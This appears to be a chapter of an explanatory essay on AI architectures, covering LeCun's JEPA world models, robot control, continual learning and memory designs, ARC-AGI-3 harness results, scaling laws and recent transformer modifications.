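If a model should learn from video, the simplest method would be to copy what works for text and predict what comes next. LeCun thinks this fails because too many futures are possible. Suppose a ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left, to position −1, or right, to position +1. If a network predicts position g and its penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is

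½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

This is smallest at g = 0, so the network learns to predict a place where the ball never goes. The same effect produces a blur in video.

A language model handles uncertainty about what comes next by giving every possible token a probability. This doesn't work for video, because nobody can list every possible frame. Modern video generators instead sample one plausible future at a time, and the results can look superb. LeCun objects that most of their computation still goes to details that don't matter, like the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

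His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The network predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels, and it learns for itself what the description should include. V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025 while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, works like this:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides large blocks of them.
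2. An encoder, E, turns the visible patches, x, into vectors.
3. A predictor, P, receives these vectors and the positions, m, of the hidden patches, and predicts the vectors of the hidden patches.
4. A second encoder, Ē, processes the complete clip, y, and supplies the correct vectors for comparison.

Training reduces the difference at the hidden positions:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖

If both encoders produced the same vector for every video, the predictor would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this failure, called collapse, V-JEPA 2 never adjusts Ē to reduce the loss. Instead, Ē's weights are a running average of E's past weights, so they change slowly and the two encoders can't easily converge on the same constant output.

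The encoder and the predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers. Unlike the transformers in chatbots, they let each patch draw on every other patch, including later ones. LeCun's best-known system is therefore no evidence that intelligence needs a replacement for the transformer. He wants to change the data and what the network predicts, which is mostly a change in training.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned

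Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the encoder's description of the scene would change after a given movement.

To move an object, someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The software tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and looks for the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the description of the picture. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes another image, and the software searches again. Each step took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a planner based on Cosmos, a model that predicts the video itself.

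In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. Octo, a transformer trained to imitate human-controlled robots, succeeded 10% to 15% of the time. The researchers ran only a couple of dozen trials of each task, and they had tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The result is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but picking up a cup is still far short of what a toddler can do.

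JEPA has also done well on the kind of test that Mitchell recommends. Infants look longer at events that should be impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured prediction error in place of looking time. They showed an earlier V-JEPA model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video produced the larger error. The model scored 98% on one set of videos but only 62% and 66% on two others. Networks that predict pixels scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

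The language models in that study also did badly, but the researchers had to ask them which video was plausible, which is a different task. These models were also much older than GPT-6 Astra. When Meta released V-JEPA 2, it published three harder tests of physical understanding, on which people scored 85% to 95%. V-JEPA 2 and the other models tested scored well below that. After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 still lacked a child's grasp of physics, perhaps because children also learn by pushing objects over and seeing what happens.

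### AMI Labs

LeCun's company has $1.03 billion in funding to try again, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also describes papers that LeCun's circle released in late May. They give a mathematical argument for the JEPA training target but also show that current models of this kind are still brittle.

In September Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). More papers followed, including a study published on 29 October by LeCun and Randall Balestriero that they say shows a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, 2026). *The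 CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model from LeCun's university group that adjusts itself while planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

This research is promising, but AMI hasn't yet shown a system that does something useful that transformer-based products can't. The company is young, so this doesn't prove LeCun wrong. But LeCun, who according to Dina calls language models a dead end, is much more confident about their limits than his alternative's results so far justify.

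The two approaches may also be compatible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, describes a Goldman Sachs report that considers world models as a layer built alongside language models. Meta has already tried a version of this by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos.

### Robots that start from a language model

Other robotics researchers have taken a language model trained on web data and trained it further to control a robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents movements as tokens, just as it does text. Software divides the range of each quantity, such as how far the gripper moves to the left, into 256 steps, and the model outputs the step numbers. A transformer can therefore produce "pick up the cup" as text or as a string of numbers that moves the arm.

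RT-2 applied knowledge from web text and pictures to physical action once it had some experience of moving an arm. When asked for something that could serve as an improvised hammer, it picked a rock, although its robot data contained no lessons about hammers. It succeeded 62% of the time with objects and settings missing from its robot training, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web data.

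In 2025 Physical Intelligence went further with π0.5, which is also built on a pretrained vision-language transformer. Its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, on jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. They made many mistakes, but they could take instructions in ordinary words, while V-JEPA 2's arm needed a picture of the result.

No approach has produced a dependable household robot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with the exception of self-driving cars, which have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Driving is easier in one respect, because roads have rules and a car should avoid contact with objects, while a robot clearing a table has to handle them. The slow progress in homes supports the critics' view that physical common sense is hard to learn from the web.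 But robot data is scarce and hands are difficult to build, so it doesn't show that the transformer is to blame.

### Tenenbaum's built-in physics

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum thinks contact with the world isn't enough either. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) points out that a mouse handles objects well without language or a huge training set, and with a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours. He infers that brains have a built-in ability to build models of the world, and that this ability doesn't simply emerge from learning to predict images or speech. He disagrees with LeCun about this almost as much as with the people who build chatbots.

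Tenenbaum wants to write such models as probabilistic programs, which represent uncertainty and can infer the probable causes of what happened. One of them predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the tower in three dimensions from a picture, then runs a rough physics engine, like the one in a video game, several times with slightly different block positions. If the tower falls in seven out of ten runs, the program predicts that it will probably fall. The program needs no training on towers, and it can also answer new questions, such as whether more red or yellow blocks will land on the floor if someone bumps the table. He reports that it matches human judgments better than any AI system has.

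Language models come in as translators. A small one can turn "a tall stack of red blocks near the edge" into code for the physics engine. In a newer prototype the language model also helps to write the program itself, and the subject is sport. Here is a simplified version. Sam may be weak, average or strong, each with probability 1/3, and races Val, who is average. The stronger athlete wins and ties go either way, so Sam's chance of winning is 0, ½ or 1. If Sam wins, then

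P(Sam is strong | win) = 1 / (0 + ½ + 1) = 67%

Now suppose someone mentions that Val had a stomach virus and raced like a weak athlete. Sam's chances of winning become ½, 1 and 1, so the same win now gives

P(Sam is strong | win) = 1 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 40%

The win counts for less because there is another explanation for it. Nobody had put illness into the model beforehand. In the prototype, the language model proposes that a virus makes people slower and adds that to the program, which does the calculation. Tenenbaum found that the results were closer to people's judgments than those of a language model alone.

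He acknowledges that the work is preliminary and that in every field where these programs predict people best, scientists wrote at least part of the code. His evidence against language models is also dated. It includes a January 2025 study of picture-reading models and a contest for third and fourth graders on which GPT-5.2 scored below 75%, and both predate the models that now match people on SimpleBench. A program that matches human judgment can still be wrong, because people misjudge towers too.

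The prototype's idea that a virus slows a rower down came from a language model, though he mentions this only in passing. It is exactly the sort of unstated everyday knowledge that common-sense tests measure.

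## Does a transformer need a persistent memory?

A language model starts every conversation with the same weights, so it loses whatever it worked out in earlier conversations unless something outside the weights has kept it. An employee can usually correct a mistake by the next day, and after six months does the job much better than at the start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this complaint in a June 2025 essay, excerpted in *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025). After building language-model tools for his podcast, he concluded that big companies make little use of the models because the models lack abilities that ordinary work requires, mainly continual learning.

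Patel compares the situation to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play once, makes mistakes and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

The comparison leaves out how much a model can already do. An experienced saxophonist could make good use of a written note that the second piece starts slower than the score indicates. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* gives a more practical reply, which is that once a user works out how to get an AI to do something, the problem stays solved.

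Patel's complaint combines three needs. During a task, a system has to hold its state, such as which files it has changed and which ideas have failed. Between sessions, it has to recall facts, for example that a client pays in euros. And over months of work it should acquire skill, so that it also handles new cases better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, describes all such learning with one formula:

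(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside the weights, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Most current products change only s.

### Memory outside the network

Retrieval is the oldest of the outside remedies. Software cuts documents and past conversations into passages, and a network turns each passage into a vector. When a request comes in, the software computes a vector for it too, then pastes the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction into the context window. The collection can be enormous because the model processes only the few passages selected, but it never sees the ones the software misses. A request to prepare the March invoice for a client will probably bring up a note about that client's currency. It may well miss a note that the accounts department is closed on Fridays,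 because that note has few words or ideas in common with the request.

A model can also do the searching itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper track of this year's ARC Prize with a system of this kind. It keeps a complete log of what a model saw and did, and lets the model search the log with code. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a system that fetched only the relevant parts of such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised systems with similar scores.

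The second remedy is to let the model write notes in files and read them later. This works only if the model can tell in advance what will matter. Notes also pile up. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its memory in prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. Its successor wrote the rules of each game as short programs, which it could test against the record of past moves.

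Compaction replaces a long history with a summary when the context window is nearly full. Replacing 175,000 tokens of work with a 5,000-token summary lets the model carry on for much longer, but most of the detail is lost. If a lost detail later turns out to matter, the model can't recover it unless the harness kept the original.

### The price of keeping everything

The simplest alternative is a context window so long that nothing has to go. The obstacle is the stored keys and values, which attention needs for every earlier token in every layer. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, in which each key and each value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

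2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The total is about 328 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions, and its weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own keys and values. An agent that processed a million tokens a day would accumulate about 82 terabytes of keys and values in a working year of 250 days.

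Longer texts also take more computation, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons that attention makes. Many recent designs store far less per token, but ordinary attention still needs more memory and computation with every token kept.

### Memories of fixed size

A recurrent state, like the fixed-size one in most of Kimi K3's layers, avoids this growth. A toy version, in which the whole memory is a vector w of two numbers, shows the drawback. The network stores the value v under the key k by adding v·k to w, and reads it back by computing w·k.

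The first item is the value 5 under the key (1, 0), which makes w = (5, 0). The second is the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The two keys overlap, so reading with the second key already gives 3 before anything has been stored there. Simply adding the new item makes matters worse. A better rule first checks what the memory returns for the new key and then adds only the correction:

w ← w + (v − w·k) k

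| | First key (should give 5) | Second key (should give 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After storing the first item | 5 | 3 |
| After adding the second item | 5.6 | 4 |
| After correcting instead of adding | 3.8 | 1 |

The correction gets the new item exactly right but damages the old one. Real layers can store much more. A state of 128 by 128 numbers can hold 128 items without interference if their keys are all at right angles. It takes up only as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it stays that size even after a million tokens.

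The correcting rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(w·k − v)², with a step size of 1. A network with this kind of memory is therefore training a small part of itself while in use. Test-time training, the method behind the best score in the 2024 ARC contest, extends the idea to the model's own weights or to a larger separate memory. In Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the end of 2024, the memory M is a small neural network, and each new token changes its weights:

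S ← βS − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient is large when the memory predicts the new value badly, so surprising text changes the memory more. The term βS extends the effect of a surprise over several tokens, and α gradually removes old content. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text.

Nested learning, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. Some parts change every few tokens and others far less often, so a passing detail can't immediately overwrite knowledge stored in the slower parts. Both designs need extra computation for updates during use. No model in the published experiments had much more than a billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

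These memories mainly help a model hold state during a long text. If the software resets the memory before the next conversation, the model loses what it learned. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise says that test-time training in general contributes to continual learning only when the system keeps the changes.

### Why new learning erases old

In the toy memory, storing the second item changed the first from 5 to 3.8. The same thing happens on a much larger scale, as catastrophic forgetting, when developers train a whole network on one subject after another. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network sums that involve a 1, then sums that involve a 2. The network lost the first set almost as soon as it began to learn the second. Pretraining largely avoids the problem because the training text mixes all subjects together, so each one recurs often, but an employee's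 experience isn't mixed in this way.

One countermeasure is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. It works well but requires storing and reprocessing them. Another is to estimate how important each weight is to the old task, Fᵢ, and penalise moving it from its old value, θᵢ*:

loss = loss on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

A large λ protects old knowledge but limits new learning. A third method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a matrix W with 7,168 rows and columns, the popular LoRA method learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains 229,376 numbers instead of 51 million. Removing the addition restores the original model. But several tasks trained into the same addition can still overwrite each other.

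Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic than most. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small number of a network's least useful units to new random values. His group developed it for a related problem, in which a network loses its ability to learn anything new after long training. The published demonstrations used networks much smaller than a modern language model, and Sutton has just co-founded a company to pursue the approach, so the cure has yet to be shown at scale.

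Even if forgetting were solved, a model at work would have very little to learn from. *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that attempts to update weights during use usually either cause catastrophic forgetting or make only tiny changes, because a day's work contains so little useful data. Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, contrasts a model that summarises documents with one that acts as an employee. The first processes thousands of similar documents, and its developer can write tests that cover the whole job. Nobody can list in advance everything an employee may have to do, and a manager may comment on a given kind of task only once. A comment such as "this report is too long" doesn't identify which of 10,000 tokens should have been different.

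### The same model with and without its reasoning

The clearest recent measurement of how much memory helps comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of small games by playing them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the history could hold about 42 screens.

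OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on games that are not public, at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness left it only the notes it chose to write:

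| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same throughout. With only its notes, Astra generally did better when it reasoned more before each move, presumably because it had to reconstruct so much. When its reasoning was preserved, the level of effort made almost no difference. Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper at every level of effort, and it used 49% fewer tokens in total on the games that Astra solved both ways.

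These results are about holding state during a task, not learning from one game to the next. They offer little support for building a new memory into the network, because the standard harness removed material that a transformer can normally consult in its context window. People remember their last move when they play the games, so the second setup is arguably the fairer comparison. ARC Prize still reports both, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own visible notes.

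By December the gap had narrowed only a little. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%. These differences suggest that some models are much better than others at writing down what they will need, a skill developers can train.

Files can provide much of what a persistent memory would. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in this year's contest on the website Kaggle, where systems must run offline on limited hardware. The entry uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made to fit on a single graphics card. Each agent tests ideas about a game with short sequences of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Only these files carry over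 when the context window fills up and a new one begins. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

Again the files mainly help by holding state during a game, though they could also carry facts from one day to the next. The score doesn't show how much they contributed, because Frieder credits many design choices together, including reinforcement learning on recordings of earlier runs for one of the selected submissions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes a weaker entry, gives a rough idea of how much memory can help. Adding a persistent symbolic memory raised that entry's score from 6.06 to 10.98, but this was one of a series of upgrades rather than a controlled comparison.

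### Remembering facts and gaining skill

Notes can also carry useful facts from one session to another, and even from one model to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that feedback stored from real use remained useful when a different model took over. A weight update to one model usually can't be transferred to another with a different design. But a manual for a known game is a set of facts, so to find out whether a system has gained skill, researchers have to test it on something its notes don't cover.

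Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, did this with the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came back several times after a gap, always with a new grid, so a stored answer was useless but a stored method was not. Every wrong answer or request for an example cost one point, and a failed puzzle cost 16. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and gave it 100 new puzzles based on the familiar rules and 100 based on rules it had never met. They compared its cost, U, with that of the same system when they wiped its memory before each puzzle, U₀:

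share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

A system that spends 4 points with memory and 10 without it has saved 60%. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert guidance | 34% | Nothing measurable |
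| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The program library worked best for remembering, but only weight training clearly improved performance on new rules. This result fits Patel's saxophone comparison better than the reply that notes are enough. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, solved 98% of the puzzles in the sequence and wrote down how, but the small model couldn't use those notes on anything new.

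However, weight training succeeded only when the small model had a stronger teacher. It learned to imitate replies from GLM, which had been given expert guidance that the small model did not receive. Some of the improvement also came from learning to use the harness. The untrained model used it so badly that it solved only 18 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. But after training it solved 47 to 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well.

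Many note-taking failures had mundane causes. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness displayed only six notes, selected before the next task was known, so the model saw the right rule on just 40 of 154 returns. The same harness kept GPT-6 Luna's notes for later only if Luna marked them as global, which it never did. When Lenton and colleagues explicitly told Luna to write, test and store a program for each rule, it saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules in all three harnesses. Better software and training could therefore meet much of the second need, recalling facts. On new rules, however, the instructions made no measurable difference.

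Patel pointed out that AI could have an advantage over employees here, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. Lenton and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having one system learn from several users with different puzzles. Training the weights on two users' puzzles saved 40% on new rules, compared with 29% for one user, but four users brought no further gain. Pooling also creates a privacy risk, since what a system learns from one person could reach another.

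### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* tries to imitate office work, which is very different from solving puzzles. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with later assignments drawing on information, methods and preferences from earlier ones. A system has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best one, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even though it could revise a failed attempt once after feedback. All the models' weights stayed frozen.

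The paper takes these results as evidence that sustained learning is hard for current systems, but a low score has other possible explanations, because one failure ends the sequence. Suppose a system never learned anything and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached. It would finish 0.75⁵ of the sequences, or 24%, and pass about 46% of all assignments. Both figures are very close to the actual results. If the later assignments are harder, a system could also be learning even though its pass rate stays steady. Running the same systems with their memory wiped between assignments, as Lenton and colleagues did, would show whether they learn from earlier assignments.

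*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more recent test on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Missing memory may be part of the reason, but a model could also fall short on judgement or accuracy, which even a new employee needs from the first day.

Both learning benchmarks are also short compared with a job. Two hundred puzzles or five assignments can show whether a system picks up a method, but not whether it is still improving after three months or has by then forgotten what it learned in the first week.

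### Could a long enough context replace training?

People who think frozen weights are enough can point to how much models now achieve with text alone. The copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis for a day and a half built on each other's results without any change to their weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together function like learning on the job.

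*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model can learn only so much from its context window. The model is in effect choosing among explanations that its training prepared it to consider. More text helps it choose, but no amount is enough if the right idea lies far outside that range. People get past this limit because their brains change as they learn.

The theory of chain of thought discussed earlier weakens the strictest form of this argument, since a transformer with unlimited notes can in principle carry out any computation, including simulating a learning brain. But that proves only that suitable weights exist. In practice, notes didn't help the small model in *Continual-ARC* with new rules, while training helped it a good deal, as we would expect if the argument were right. This evidence would be more convincing if the strongest models showed the same pattern,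 and Lenton and colleagues say that more powerful models may be better at deciding what to store.

### What the laboratories say

The heads of leading laboratories agree that something is missing but disagree about how hard it will be to add. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer, reports that Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In an interview republished as Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says that long context won't solve long-term intelligence, and that agents still need memory, consolidation and a way to avoid forgetting. Consolidation means turning particular experiences into lasting knowledge, which is much closer to the third need than to the first two.

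Some companies think the network itself has to change. Zuzanna Stamirowska, whose company Pathway sells an alternative, says in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that transformers are naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. The evidence so far doesn't favour her explanation over a simpler one. Catastrophic forgetting was a problem for neural networks nearly thirty years before the transformer existed. In *Continual-ARC*, training a standard LoRA adapter added to an existing model produced a lasting gain, although the method needed a stronger model as a teacher.

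## Could scale and modest changes to the design be enough?

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5%, and as far as outsiders know, both are transformers. People who think the design lacks nothing fundamental see the same pattern in one field after another. Critics say the network is missing a part it needs, then developers give it more computation, better data and a few adjustments, and it learns to do the job without that part.

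### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton, who now criticises language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that can use far more computation.

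His clearest example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years writing human understanding of the game into their programs. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

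Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the available computing power were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that within a few years, methods that can use more of it outperform those that rely on human knowledge. He says people should not build in ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the real world is too complicated for simple accounts of them. This is nearly the opposite of Marcus's 2020 programme, which would start with built-in frameworks for space, time and causality.

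The lesson supports transformers less than people often assume. Sutton recommends search and learning, which also covers Chollet's program synthesis, a form of search. The winning methods also contain much human design. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Brooks (2019) replied that image-recognition networks can find an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to. People designed attention too. The history Sutton describes is a good reason to distrust hand-written facts about the world, but not a reason to choose one general-purpose network over another.

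### The scaling law

Scaling laws turn the bet on computation into a numerical forecast. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token in next-token prediction. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always know what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The researchers estimated from their experiments that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

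They used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model would get a loss of 1.94 if it gave every correct token a probability of about 14%. Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights, took about the same amount of computation to train because it used only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

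The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team had rounded its exponents too much, and its fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. The table compares the two versions, using the unrounded corrected constants:

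| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The third model would need about 100 times as much training computation as Chinchilla, because that computation grows with N times D. The corrected formula reduces the predicted gain by a little over a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.09, and the estimated gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor from 0.25 to 0.16.

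The best balance between size and data isn't universal either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that the recommended size for Gopher's computing budget was 40 billion or 73 billion weights, depending on the dataset and the fitting method, and it used its own constants for this reason. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models keep improving during very long training runs, but more slowly than the formula predicts. This matters because developers now deliberately train small models for far longer than the formula recommends, to make them cheap to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and Llama 3 8B on about 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

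### Why a lower loss doesn't guarantee an ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and an important skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on carrying a digit correctly, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. We can't use the formula to predict whether such a change will happen at a given size.

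Small differences in loss can also come with large differences in test scores. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, or 0.03 lower with the corrected constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

E isn't a limit on ability either. A model that reached it would be perfect at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead, so the formula doesn't cover much of what has improved since 2024. The scaling law is good evidence that next-token prediction keeps improving as models grow, but it takes a further argument to show that this leads to reliable reasoning or common sense.

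### What has changed inside the network

Developers have changed the transformer a good deal since 2017, mostly to make large networks and long texts affordable.

**Mixtures of experts** let a model have far more weights than it uses for any one token. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs. Training has to keep the load balanced, or a few experts would get most of the training. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from GShard, a translation model with over 600 billion weights, to Mixtral, an open model that picked two large experts per token. When a model has only a few large experts, they tend to learn the same common skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead chooses among hundreds of small ones.

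**Sparse attention** compares each token with only part of the earlier text. In some layers, *DeepSeek-V4* merges every four stored entries into one, and a scoring step that takes little computation selects which merged entries to use. The technical notes *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* give the number selected as 1,024. With a million tokens of text, the full attention step therefore handles 1,024 entries out of 250,000. Other layers merge every 128 entries into one and compare the new token with all of the roughly 7,800 merged entries. A short window of recent tokens stays uncompressed. At a million tokens, the model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much storage for keys and values. However, merging can lose fine details, and the scoring step can miss entries that contain them.

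**Hybrids** replace most attention layers with linear attention, a form of the fixed-size memory described earlier. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights and three linear layers for every ordinary one. At a million tokens, it needs about a quarter of the memory and computation it would need if every layer used ordinary attention. This is expected, since only a quarter of its layers keep a growing record. Developers can also convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) ranks the layers of Qwen3 models by importance, keeps ordinary attention in the top quarter, and converts the rest to linear attention, reusing most of their old attention weights.

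Yuan and colleagues object that mixtures of experts and sparse attention improve efficiency without adding sequential depth or guaranteeing exact symbolic work. That is true, but a small change to a layer can also affect what the layer can compute. Solar Open 2's linear layers include a "negative-eigenvalue extension", which lets an update reverse the sign of a value in the running state. If the state holds 5 and each press of a light switch multiplies it by −1, the sign records whether the number of presses is odd or even, however many there are. A similar update can swap two stored values, as the cup puzzle requires. The extension makes such updates possible, but Solar Open 2 may not have learned to use them.

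### Where the progress came from

If scale explains most of the progress so far, there is less reason to think a new design is necessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. But developers also get better performance from the same computation. Researchers measure this as an efficiency gain, where a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

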